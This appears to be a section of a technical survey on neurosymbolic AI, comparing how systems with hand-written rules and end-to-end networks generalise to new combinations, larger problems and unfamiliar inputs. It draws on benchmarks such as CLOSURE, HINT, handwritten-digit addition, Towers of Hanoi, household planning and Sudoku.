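CLEVR's rendered scenes are easy to read, so researchers can test new combinations in the questions alone. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) took expressions that match one object to another, such as "the same size as the brown cube", and placed them in seven kinds of question where CLEVR doesn't use them. All the words and operations were familiar. The researchers trained the parser of Yi and colleagues' system on all 700,000 of CLEVR's annotated programs, far more than the few hundred it needs for ordinary questions. The last two columns show accuracy after further training with 36 examples of each new kind, which for the neurosymbolic system included the correct programs.

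| Use of the matching expression | Neurosymbolic | MAC (end-to-end) | Neurosymbolic, after examples | MAC, after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined by "and" to a position | 33.3% | 63.7% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Joined by "or" to a simple description | 69.5% | 75.2% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Joined by "or" to a position | 50.4% | 70.4% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Containing a position | 98.3% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
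| Contained in a position | 97.3% | 76.8% | 100% | 95.6% |
| In a comparison with a simple description | 96.1% | 65.3% | 100% | 80.7% |
| In a comparison with a position | 95.4% | 66.2% | 100% | 83.3% |

The parser handled new comparisons but often mistranslated questions that joined a matching expression to something else with "and" or "or". On those questions, the neurosymbolic system did worse than MAC. Its accuracy also varied by 18 to 28 points (one standard deviation) between training runs, so whether a parser learned to extend the pattern depended partly on chance. With 36 examples of each kind, the whole system reached 100 per cent without any change to the hand-written operations, so the operations had not caused the errors.

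Written operations can help a system handle new combinations. Neural module networks, such as IEP, learn their operations instead. Bahdanau and colleagues gave one of these networks the correct program for every question, and it still scored only 45 to 65 per cent on the three "and" and "or" tests. Its modules had learned to work in the arrangements found in training and often failed in others. Redesigning the modules to pass less information to each other raised the scores to between 86 and 92 per cent.

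The recovery after 36 examples depended on having the programs for those examples. When the new examples came with answers only, the parser had to find suitable programs by trial and error. This worked for six of the seven kinds of question, but accuracy on the "and" questions reached only 51 per cent because the parser never tried the right program. MAC learned from the answers directly and reached 93 per cent.

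### New combinations inside the image

The objects in an image can also combine familiar properties in new ways. In CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, the training cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and the cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swap the two colour sets. Kamali and colleagues report that NeSyCoCo's accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent on the familiar colours to 78.8 per cent on the swapped ones. The accuracy of MDETR, an end-to-end model, fell from 99.7 to 76.2 per cent, and that of LEFT from 99.5 to 76.2 per cent.

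The hand-written logic gave almost no protection against the swap. The program treats "red" and "cube" as separate concepts, but the networks that recognise them can still confuse the two. No cube in the training images was red, so a network could use redness as evidence that an object was not a cube. The program relies on the concept extractor to tell the concepts apart, and that assumption fails after the swap.

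The neurosymbolic advantage looks larger on ReaSCAN, where a command describes an object and the system has to find it in a simple grid world. Kamali and colleagues report that NeSyCoCo averaged 97.5 per cent over seven tests of new combinations, compared with 85.2 for the best end-to-end model. Most of the gap comes from one test, in which commands link their clauses with "that is" instead of "and". NeSyCoCo scored 95.9 per cent on it and the end-to-end model 21.7. The averages on the other six tests were only about two points apart. NeSyCoCo's parser was a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters. Its training data surely contained "that is" many times, so the construction was new only to the end-to-end model.

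Accuracy on new combinations also depends on how a system combines uncertain concepts. LEFT gave "red and square" the lower of the two concepts' scores, although the scores for different concepts could have very different ranges. NeSyCoCo puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. In a version without word vectors, this and related changes raised the ReaSCAN average from 92.5 to 96.5 per cent, and accuracy on a test with red squares from 80.3 to 91.7 per cent. Soft versions of logical operations can therefore cause errors on new combinations even when the program is right.

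### Puzzles with new digits, rules and strategies

In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe asked whether a system that has learned to recognise symbols can automatically reason with them in new ways. They built the Iterative Logic Tensor Network, which takes an image of a number puzzle and estimates the probability of each digit in each cell. It then adjusts these probabilities step by step to better satisfy fuzzy-logic versions of the rules. Training compares the probabilities with the finished solution at every step. The other system in the table is their "grounding-only" baseline.

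| Test | Iterative system | "Grounding-only" baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use digits 5 to 9 after training on 0 to 4 | 31 of 50 puzzles | 4 of 50 puzzles |
| New arithmetic rules | 52% | 22% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 36% | 4% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that recognising symbols is necessary but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs its own training objective. But the baseline's name is misleading, because the researchers trained it to go from the image to the finished solution in a single step, not just to recognise digits. It had to learn recognition and reasoning together, without the intermediate steps that the iterative system received. The comparison is good evidence that many small steps work better than one large step on these puzzles, but we can infer little from it about what recognition alone can achieve.

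A more direct test would pair a trained digit reader with an ordinary puzzle solver. The solver would need no training in reasoning and would be as reliable on hard puzzles as on easy ones, as long as the reader got every clue right. But both systems in the study recognised only about 95 per cent of the digits they had trained on. If a reader had that accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get every clue right in only 28 per cent of puzzles with 25 clues.

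Shahid and Rothe also gave the iterative system the correct symbols and trained only its reasoning. This version solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the one that read images. They suggest that uncertain readings force the system to learn more robust reasoning. The result reflects how this system learns to apply its rules, so it does not extend to systems with a written solver, which would not get worse when given correct clues.

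In the test with unseen digits, both systems named almost none of the new digits correctly. The iterative system could still apply the rule that all digits in a row must differ, because it could distinguish a 7 from an 8 even though it could not name either. A puzzle therefore seems to count as solved if the grid obeys the rules, which is easier than filling in the right digits. Of the three tests, only the hard puzzles clearly involve combination shift, and they also test size shift because they need longer chains of reasoning.

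### When the system also learns the rules

HINT, a benchmark introduced in *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics* (2021), provides training data of handwritten expressions such as 2 + 3 × 9, labelled only with their results. A system is given no arithmetic rules, so it has to learn from these examples how to read the symbols, group them in the right order and work out what each one means. The test set uses only new handwriting, with separate parts for new expressions within the training range and expressions beyond it.

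The system in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) beat the previous best accuracy on HINT by 23 per cent. One network reads the symbols, another arranges them in a tree, and a search looks for a short program that captures the meaning of each symbol. If the result is wrong, the system looks for a small change to the reading, the tree or the programs that would make it right, then trains on the corrected version, much as in abductive learning. People supplied only general building blocks, such as zero, adding one, testing for equality and recursion.

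Writing rules as programs does not by itself make them general. Li and colleagues prove that four of their building blocks are enough to reproduce any finite dataset, because a program can simply list every training input with its answer. Such a program would be perfect in training and useless on anything new. They suggest that generalising to new combinations requires two further properties. One is equivariance, which means that swapping one symbol for another of the same kind changes the output in the corresponding way. A system that knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can then work out "jump twice". The other is compositionality:

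$$f(a \oplus b) = f(a) \otimes f(b)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $a$ and $b$ are inputs, $\oplus$ joins two inputs and $\otimes$ joins two outputs. The equation means that the output for a combined input depends only on the outputs for its parts. CLEVR's written operations have this property by construction. The standard question parser in CLOSURE has no such guarantee, which is consistent with its failures on familiar expressions joined by "and" or "or". Li and colleagues hypothesise that these properties are linked to generalisation, and point to their own system and two earlier ones that have both properties and generalise well.

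## Do they solve problems larger than those they were trained on?

Written rules have their clearest advantage under size shift, because the same rule works at any length. An addition program can handle longer numbers unchanged, and the concept extractor needs no further training because the images in a long number look like those in a short one.

In experiments, these systems mostly do solve problems larger than those they were trained on. However, a longer problem gives the learned perception component more chances to misread something, and exact calculation with uncertain symbols can take exponentially longer.

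### Adding longer numbers

In *MRKL Systems* (2022), a language model picks out the numbers in a typed question and passes them to a calculator. The model was trained only on questions with single-digit numbers, but its accuracy on addition was 100 per cent for numbers of every length from one to nine digits. This is the easiest form of size shift, because typed digits are hard to misread.

In *Deep Symbolic Learning*, Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2022) built a system that had to learn both to recognise handwritten digits and to add them. It stores the addition rule in two tables, one for the digit to write down and one for the carry. The researchers trained it on single-digit numbers and then on two-digit numbers, with only the sums as labels. The system filled in both tables perfectly, and the researchers then tested it on numbers with up to 1,000 digits.

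| Digits in each number | Whole sums correct | Prediction from reading errors alone | Single digits of the sum correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| 15 | 64.1% | 63.5% | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.5% |

The prediction assumes that a sum is right only when the system reads every image correctly. The digit reader was right 98.5 per cent of the time, and two $N$-digit numbers contain $2N$ images, so the predicted accuracy is $0.985^{2N}$. The measured accuracy stays close to this, as expected if the learned rules caused none of the errors.

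On 1,000-digit sums, the system never got a whole answer right, although 96.5 per cent of the digits in its answers were correct. A misread digit causes an error in its own column and sometimes changes a carry, but it doesn't affect the rest of the answer.

Daniele and colleagues also trained the system to say whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on rows of four images, and it reached 98.7 per cent accuracy on rows of 20. One misread image flips the answer, so the system must have misread fewer than one image in a thousand. Telling 0s from 1s is much easier than telling ten digits apart.

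### How reading errors add up

If an extractor reads each symbol correctly with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it reads all $n$ symbols correctly with probability $p^n$. With 99 per cent accuracy per symbol, that probability is about 90 per cent for 10 symbols and 37 per cent for 100, as in the earlier example of two 50-digit numbers. Raising it to 90 per cent for 100 symbols would require 99.9 per cent accuracy per symbol. Real errors often cluster, for instance when one person writes every 7 like a 1, so more problems are free of errors than the formula predicts.

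The formula helps to interpret an experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*. Their system, NToC, also learns its rules. It alternates between training the digit reader and searching for logical rules that fit the reader's output and the labelled sums. The researchers trained it on three-digit numbers and compared it with DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules from the start, and with two neural networks, an LSTM (a standard network for sequences) and a DNC (which has a separate memory).

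The last column of the table shows the per-image accuracy that would produce each system's results if errors were independent and came only from the images.

| System | 5-digit numbers | 10-digit numbers | 20-digit numbers | Implied accuracy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NToC (rules learned) | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% |
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 89.7% | 80.9% | Timed out | 98.9%, 98.9% |
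| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 98.7%, 98.6%, 98.6% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% | 98.0%, 97.6%, 97.4% |

Judging by its implied accuracy per image, NToC made no more errors per column in long numbers than in short ones, and this is almost as true of the DNC. Only the LSTM clearly got worse per column as the numbers grew. NToC beat the DNC on 20-digit numbers mainly because it made slightly fewer errors per column at every length, and those small differences compounded over 20 columns.

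The networks probably did well because of how they received the numbers. Every system got the images one column at a time, starting with the units, so each already had the most important part of the rule, that the same step repeats. A network that received all the images at once would have to learn this. All the systems also trained first on 100 images of digits.

Most of NToC's errors came from unfamiliar handwriting. When Liu and colleagues built the long numbers from images the systems had seen in training, NToC reached 91.9 per cent with 20 digits, compared with 73.3 for the DNC and 60.7 for the LSTM.

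### When the system has to find the digits first

In all these handwriting experiments, the images were already cut into single digits. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) introduces DeepObjectLog, which instead receives one picture containing several digits, labelled only with their sum. A network proposes a fixed number of candidate objects and gives each one a probability of being a digit at all, along with a probability for each of the ten digits. The logic then works as in DeepProbLog, except that a candidate that is not a digit counts as 0.

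The training pictures had at most three digits. The table compares DeepObjectLog with CoSA, the best of the end-to-end models on larger pictures.

| Test pictures | DeepObjectLog | CoSA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 digits | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| 4 digits | 69.7% | 52.2% |
| 5 digits | 44.1% | 25.1% |

DeepObjectLog, the neurosymbolic system, did better than CoSA on pictures with more digits, although the results with four digits varied a lot (by about 11 points for DeepObjectLog and 14 for CoSA). However, its accuracy fell much faster than it would have if the error rate per digit had stayed the same. If the ordinary test pictures had two digits on average, a constant error rate would give about 89 per cent accuracy with four digits and 86 per cent with five. More digits must therefore have made each one harder to find or read. A crowded picture looks different from a sparse one, so for this system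 a shift in size also involves some perceptual shift.

The system also cannot represent more objects than its fixed number of candidates. Within that limit, Colamonaco and colleagues tested it on pictures of five-card hands, which had more cards than the hands it had seen in training. It named the type of hand correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.3 per cent for the best end-to-end model.

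### Towers of Hanoi with more pieces

In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

Liu and colleagues trained NToC to predict the best next move from pictures of five-disc puzzles in which handwritten digits gave the disc sizes. On puzzles with seven or nine discs, NToC was right 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent for the LSTM, 66.7 per cent for the DNC and 89.0 per cent for DeepProbLog with the correct rules. The intended solution compares only the top discs on the three pegs, so the number of discs underneath should not matter.

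The choice of odd numbers matters because the shortest solution starts by moving the smallest disc to the target peg if the number of discs is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. The top discs look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the top discs and works for five discs can also work for seven and nine, but would give the wrong first move for six.

Duggan and colleagues gave the puzzle to a simulated robot arm, with coloured blocks instead of discs and marked areas instead of pegs. They compared a neurosymbolic system with π0, an open-weight vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. In one version, π0 received only the command to play Towers of Hanoi. In another, it received the steps of an optimal plan one by one.

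| | Neurosymbolic system | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50, each of picking up and placing one block | 300 puzzle episodes, half of them complete three-block solutions |
| Source of the plan | A symbolic planner | The network itself, or an optimal plan from outside |
| Sensor data | Two cameras and the state of the arm and gripper | The same |
| Other help | A trained block detector; people's labels for the moves; the start and goal in symbolic form | Pretraining on other robot data |
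| Training time | 34 minutes | More than a day and a half |

A solver inferred the planning model, as in the group's earlier work on learning from a few demonstrations, but people still chose the model's form and supplied the labels. The neurosymbolic system trained without demonstrations of the puzzle being solved, and neither system trained on four blocks.

| Task | Neurosymbolic system | π0 alone | π0 with optimal plans |
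|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training π0 alone also used about 80 times as much energy as training the neurosymbolic system.

With three blocks, planning explains little of the difference between π0 and the neurosymbolic system. A robot that completes each move 87 per cent of the time would complete seven in a row about 38 per cent of the time, close to π0's 34 per cent. At 99 per cent per move, the figure is 93 per cent, close to the neurosymbolic system's 95. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every move is equally likely to succeed, and π0 failed mostly in the early moves. But Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to faulty movements, such as missed grasps, rather than to a wrong order of moves.

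The four-block puzzles did expose a planning failure. By the same estimate, π0 should have solved about 12 per cent of them, but it solved none. It seemed to repeat the three-block solution and took the first block to the right-hand area, although a four-block solution starts by moving it to the middle one. The version with optimal plans made the same mistake, because the network that controlled the arm did not follow the correct instructions it was given.

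The experiment is good evidence that this neurosymbolic system can solve a larger puzzle than any it trained on. It is weaker evidence of how much the symbolic planner contributed, because the two systems also controlled the arm differently. The neurosymbolic system's controllers received only the positions of the relevant objects relative to the gripper, so their input for a move was much the same wherever it came in the puzzle. π0 worked from whole images. Its fine-tuning also used a default setting meant for a different format of movement data, although the researchers found that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

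A cleaner test would keep the controller and change only the source of the plan. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by adding a hand-written parser to an existing vision-language-action model. The parser splits an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" into single steps, and a hand-written check on the gripper helps decide when a grasping or placing step is finished. With five demonstrations per task, success on long tasks was 42.0 per cent, against 29.3 per cent for the original model. On a real robot, success rose from 40 to 60 per cent.

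However, the standard error of the 29.3 per cent figure was 14.7 points, so the difference on long tasks could be due to chance. The new system also trained further on its own successful attempts. Because it trained on the same long tasks, the experiment tests whether a written plan helps with long tasks, but not with tasks longer than those in training.

### Long household tasks

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) applies planning to two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. A typical task is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere else. The agent first explores. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, chooses where to look, and a program records what the agent finds. To reduce misreadings, the program records an object's location only if several views or a successful interaction support it.

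The agent then plans without looking again. A language model proposes actions, and a planning model blocks any action whose requirements are not met, such as taking something out of a closed fridge. A search procedure tries sequences of actions and estimates how close each one comes to the goal.

With models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the agent completed 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent in ALFWorld. When the largest of these models chose each action directly from the current image, it completed 62.5 per cent in VirtualHome and 26.9 per cent in ALFWorld. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model used in the same way, completed 91.0 and 50.8 per cent.

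These comparisons mix the effects of planning and exploration. Another experiment separates them by giving every method the same record of the scene and the same 27-billion-parameter model.

| How the model planned | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote out a plan directly | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Reasoned at length first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Planning model blocked impossible actions | 98.5% | 32.3% |
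| Search without blocking | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Search with blocking | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Either addition was enough in VirtualHome, but ALFWorld needed both, probably because its tasks are longer and involve more objects that are easy to confuse. Successful plans in ALFWorld averaged 8.0 actions and ran to as many as 30, while no plan in VirtualHome needed more than eight. A plan can still fail to reach the goal when all its actions are possible, and much of a search is wasted if it includes impossible actions.

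Most of the remaining failures came from exploration. For example, the agent overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop, and no planner can make up for an object missing from its record. The agent also had some help with the goal, which a fixed parser extracted from the simulators' symbolic descriptions.

None of the models was trained on these tasks, so there was no training size to exceed. The results are still relevant to size shift because they suggest that explicit planning matters more as plans get longer.

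### The cost of exact calculation

Making each of two numbers one digit longer multiplies the number of possible readings of the images by 100. Summing the probabilities of these readings exactly, a #P-hard problem called weighted model counting, can therefore quickly become too slow.

Systems can run out of time on quite small problems. In the comparison by Daniele and colleagues, DeepProbLog added two-digit numbers but timed out with four digits. DeepStochLog, a related language, managed four digits but not 15. DeepProbLog got further in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, probably because it received the numbers column by column. It handled ten digits there and timed out at 20. The way a program is written can therefore matter as much as the length of the problem.

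The simplest solution is to choose the most probable digit for each image and run the program once. The system of Daniele and colleagues does this, and it took 0.27 seconds to process a test set of 1,000-digit sums. However, this method ignores the other possible readings. Suppose the first image is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and the second is a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most probable reading is 4 and 5, which gives 9 with probability 0.36. But two readings give 10 (4 and 6, or 5 and 5), and their probabilities add up to 0.48, so the method returns the less likely sum. This rarely matters when one digit is much more probable than the others in each image, but it matters more when images are blurred or unfamiliar.

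Marra and colleagues describe several other ways to reduce the cost.

| Method | How it saves work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Trains on a random selection of the readings that fit the label | Precision: the training signal is noisy and can miss the right reading |
| Upper and lower bounds | Stops once the range for a probability is narrow enough | An exact figure; narrowing the range can still take long |
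| Searching for readings as needed | Avoids listing every reading in advance | A guarantee of speed: the search itself can be slow |
| Faster circuits on graphics processors | Evaluates many parts of the formula at once | No accuracy, but the circuit can still grow too large to build |
| Local probabilities | Trains on the probability of each symbol given the others | The probability of the whole solution; answering can still require a solver |
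| A learned substitute | Trains a second network to predict the result of the calculation | Exactness: the answer again depends on a fitted network |

*A-NeSI* (2022) replaces exact calculation with a neural network that takes the digit probabilities and estimates the most likely sum. Its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. It added two 15-digit numbers about as accurately as exact calculation would, while competing systems stopped at four digits. The method makes long sums practical but loses some of the advantage of written rules, because a network trained to imitate an addition program is not guaranteed to work at every length as the program does.

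Training and testing can also require different amounts of computation. A system can train on short problems, where exact calculation takes little computation, and then use only one reading of each image on long ones. That works well for addition, because the program is fast once the digits are known. Other problems stay hard even when every symbol is certain. A planner may have to search through a huge number of action sequences, so Albinhassan and colleagues limited the search to 250 seconds per task. Only their smallest model failed because the search reached this limit, and only in ALFWorld.

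## What happens when the inputs themselves look different?

Written rules give no direct protection against perceptual shift, because the concept extractor is an ordinary neural network that can fail on blurred, rotated or otherwise unfamiliar images. The wrong answer can come with high confidence. If a smudged 4 gets a probability of 0.95 of being a 9, and the 5 next to it is read correctly with a probability of 0.99, the system adds them and answers 14 with a probability of about 0.94.

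In *NeurASP* (2023), a Sudoku solver could handle several variants of the puzzle with the same digit reader once the researchers added the extra rules. But for variants in colour, they had to change the reader's input from one colour channel to three and retrain the reader.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) isolates the effect of misread concepts. It flips each correct concept label with a fixed probability, then passes the labels to a circuit that applies the true rules exactly. Every answer is correct when no labels are flipped, so the concept errors account for the entire drop in accuracy when some are.

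A system can also answer correctly while misreading the concepts behind the answer. In one digit-addition experiment in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024), a training method averaged 70 per cent accuracy on answers but only 47 per cent on the underlying symbols.

### Tests of Scallop on images and speech

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared end-to-end models with systems written in Scallop, the language that keeps only the k most probable results. On each task, both used the same kind of network to process the input, but the end-to-end model replaced the program with learned layers.

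The researchers tested corruptions and adversarial attacks. Corruptions, such as fog, blur and rotation, imitate the effects of weather or a poor camera. Adversarial attacks are small changes calculated to cause errors, and the attacker in these tests had full access to the system. The study gives each loss as a share of ordinary accuracy. The table converts these losses into accuracies for k = 3, the only setting above 1 that the researchers used on every task.

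| Task | End-to-end: ordinary → corrupted | Neurosymbolic: ordinary → corrupted | End-to-end, attacked | Neurosymbolic, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% → 61.2% | 98.6% → 78.9% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% → 50.4% | 97.8% → 63.3% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| How many of five digits are 3 or 4 | 97.5% → 70.4% | 98.1% → 83.9% | 66.9% | 89.3% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 77.2% → 62.1% | 71.3% → 58.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
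| Leaves | 86.3% → 60.2% | 81.8% → 57.5% | 34.5% | 24.1% |
| Whether a path joins two dots | 72.6% (not tested) | 73.4% (not tested) | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% (not tested) | 84.8% (not tested) | 29.0% | 11.1% |

The neurosymbolic system did better on the digit tasks, but it still misread more digits when they were corrupted. If errors are independent, its accuracy on sums implies that it read about 99 per cent of ordinary digits correctly and between 86 and 89 per cent of corrupted ones. The program couldn't prevent those misreadings, but it introduced no errors of its own. In the end-to-end model, the layers that had learned to add also received unfamiliar values.

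The advantage disappeared on photographs and leaves. The rules for photographs defined ten classes through 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal". They distinguished a cat from a dog only by the cat's retractable claws, which a small photograph is unlikely to show. Detecting these concepts was therefore harder for the network than naming the animal. Corruption reduced both systems' accuracy by about a fifth, so the neurosymbolic one remained less accurate.

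Attacks did the most damage on the task with dots and paths. When Richards and colleagues plotted the concepts, they found that the neurosymbolic system signalled its answer by switching a single dot on or off, whatever the image showed, instead of locating the dots and lines. This problem was not visible in the system's accuracy without attacks, which matched the end-to-end model's.

The researchers compared accuracy across groups of speakers. The end-to-end model was 6.5 points less accurate for under-represented groups than for the majority. For the neurosymbolic system, which built words from phonemes, the gap was 11.2 points at k = 3, 6.6 at k = 15 and 2.6 at k = 20. The researchers did not test corrupted speech, such as speech with background noise.

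They also measured calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On ordinary inputs, the average mismatch was nearly the same for both kinds of system on most digit tasks. On photographs, it was 13 points for the end-to-end model and 16 to 18 for the neurosymbolic ones. The worst mismatches were usually larger in the neurosymbolic systems, partly because Scallop drops unlikely results and its probabilities need not add up to 1.

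The same study found that rules reduced the need for training data on only some tasks. With 5 per cent of the data, the neurosymbolic system got 91.7 per cent of three-digit sums right, compared with 17.8 per cent for the end-to-end model. It scored lower than the end-to-end model on photographs (30.1 per cent against 41.1) and speech (42.1 per cent against 44.6).

### Vehicles with unfamiliar textures

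*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces CLEVR's simple solids with model vehicles and varies how complicated they look. The easy version has plain vehicles. The hard version keeps the same layouts and questions, but gives some parts different colours or materials and covers the objects with random textures. Questions were parsed with over 99 per cent accuracy, so nearly all the difference in performance comes from reading the images.

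| System | Trained and tested on easy | Trained on easy, tested on hard | Trained and tested on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM (end-to-end) | 60.0% | 56.0% | 50.5% |
| MDETR (end-to-end) | 93.4% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Concept Learner | 95.1% | 76.9% | 85.1% |
| System of Yi and colleagues | 95.2% | 73.1% | 92.7% |
| The same system with probabilities | 96.8% | 79.8% | 95.4% |

Yi and colleagues' system lost 22 points of accuracy on the unfamiliar textures, while MDETR lost 14. But when both were trained on textured vehicles, Yi and colleagues' system was 12 points ahead, so its design could handle the hard images if it had trained on similar ones. MDETR's pretraining on 1.3 million image-text pairs may explain some of its robustness. FiLM lost little, but its accuracy was already low.

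The last row shows an easy improvement. The original program uses the scene parser's most probable reading at every step. Li and colleagues changed it to multiply the probabilities across all the steps and choose the most probable overall result, which recovered almost seven points.

Neurosymbolic systems did better when the objects looked the same but their frequencies changed. In one test, the colours, materials and shapes that were common in training became rare, and vice versa. MDETR fell from 90.7 to 57.0 per cent, and the system of Yi and colleagues from 92.5 to 71.3. Li and colleagues credit the separate training of the Yi system's scene parser, which kept biases in the images from mixing with biases in the answers. The Concept Learner, which learns its concepts from answers, fell to 55.1 per cent.

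### When rules expose or repair a misreading

Rules can correct the extractor's mistakes when the task contains redundant information. A complete Sudoku row contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If the system has correctly read eight of them as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, the last must be a 7, even if the extractor gives that image a 0.6 probability of being a 1 and a 0.3 probability of being a 7. Rules can't catch a misread digit in a single addition with an unknown sum, because any two digits have a sum.

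The redundancy comes from the task, so addition can have it too. If a system reads 4 + 5 = 9 on a receipt as 9 + 5 = 9, it can detect a mistake because the sum doesn't match the printed total. It can't tell which digit is wrong, because 4 + 5 and 9 + 0 both fit the total, so it has to choose between them by their probabilities.

In *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020) measured both effects on 3,000 Sudoku puzzles with an average of 36 handwritten clues each. One method passed the most probable digit for each clue to a solver. The other searched for the valid grid that made the whole set of clue images most probable. A refinement of the second method also required the clues to allow only one solution, as in any proper Sudoku.

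| Method | Clues read correctly | Puzzles solved | No solution found | Wrong grid returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable digits | 94.75% | 14.67% | 84.43% | 0.90% |
| Most probable valid grid | 99.69% | 92.33% | 0% | 7.67% |
| Most probable valid grid, one solution only | 99.72% | 92.93% | 0% | 7.07% |

The first method solved few puzzles, but nearly all its failures were detectable, because a misread clue usually made the puzzle unsolvable. The second method corrected most of these failures, but it always returned a valid grid, so the share of puzzles given a wrong grid that looked right rose from about 1 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer the first method, or use the second only when few clues need changing.

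Using the rules to correct misread digits also worked with a less accurate digit reader. When Mulamba and colleagues stopped training early, the network read about 88 per cent of clues correctly, and applying the rules raised this to 98 per cent. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), the system also learned the rules of Sudoku. The solver corrected 20 per cent of grids, and the system solved 93.3 per cent in total. *Sudoku Assistant* (Guns, Gamba and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that combines machine learning with a constraint solver and reads paper puzzles through a phone camera.

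These experiments used ordinary test images of handwritten digits. Errors on unfamiliar-looking images may be harder to repair, because the extractor's probabilities can themselves be wrong. In the row above, suppose the extractor gives the real 1 a probability of 0.98 of being a 1 and 0.01 of being a 7. The correct reading of the two doubtful images then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294, and the swapped reading 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. But if unfamiliar handwriting makes the extractor give the real 7 a probability of 0.9999 of being a 1 and 0.0001 of being a 7, instead of 0.6 and 0.3, the swapped reading becomes about 100 times as probable as the correct one. The system would then change the real 1, which it had read correctly, to a 7. Even on ordinary images, better-calibrated probabilities raised the share of solved puzzles from 92.9 to 94.3 per cent.

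### Adapting a network with rules instead of labels

Rules can also help retrain an extractor on unlabelled data from a new setting. Updating a model during use is called test-time adaptation. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), most work on it deals with changes such as corruptions, new sensors and new styles.

*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used rules that a program had extracted from training data, so its results are only indirect evidence about hand-written rules. A typical rule limits the proportions of the box around a car to a range that contains 98 per cent of training examples. During adaptation, the system measures how far its predictions break the rules and adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to reduce the violations.

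In the study's clearest perceptual shift, an object detector trained on KITTI driving images was tested on Cityscapes driving images with heavy rain added. Adaptation cut violations by 31 per cent and raised the detection score from 25.5 to 27.0 out of 100, while the best competing method, which used no rules, reached 25.7. On an ordinary photograph test, violations fell by 22 per cent but accuracy rose only from 80.47 to 80.51 per cent, so fewer violations don't necessarily mean more correct answers. The limits can also become wrong. For example, a limit on a car's width in pixels may not hold for a different camera.

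A more serious risk is that the network adapts towards a consistent but wrong reading. Turning digit images upside down makes 6s look like 9s and vice versa. If the network still recognised the other digits, every Sudoku row would satisfy the rules, so the rules could not correct the swap. *Verification Learning* (2025) analyses learning from only unlabelled data and rules, and points out that any renaming of the digits leaves a Sudoku valid. In the worst case, a system could satisfy every rule while misreading every digit, however much data it had.

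Starting from a trained network and changing few of its parameters makes a complete renaming less likely, but it doesn't help if the shift has already caused a consistent swap. More varied data can help when the rules are less symmetrical. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the labelled sums 5 + 4 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allow more than one reading of the digits, but including 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one. Receipts with legible totals could provide the same kind of information during adaptation. For Sudoku, someone would have to label a few digits from the new setting.

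### Bounds on the effect of a disturbance

Some researchers try to prove limits on how much a disturbance can change a system's output. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) derives such limits for two kinds of probabilistic reasoning and uses existing methods for the neural networks. It also shows that checking robustness exactly is #P-hard in general. *CARE* (2022) uses domain knowledge to obtain stronger guarantees and approximates the reasoning with a graph neural network to keep the computation manageable.

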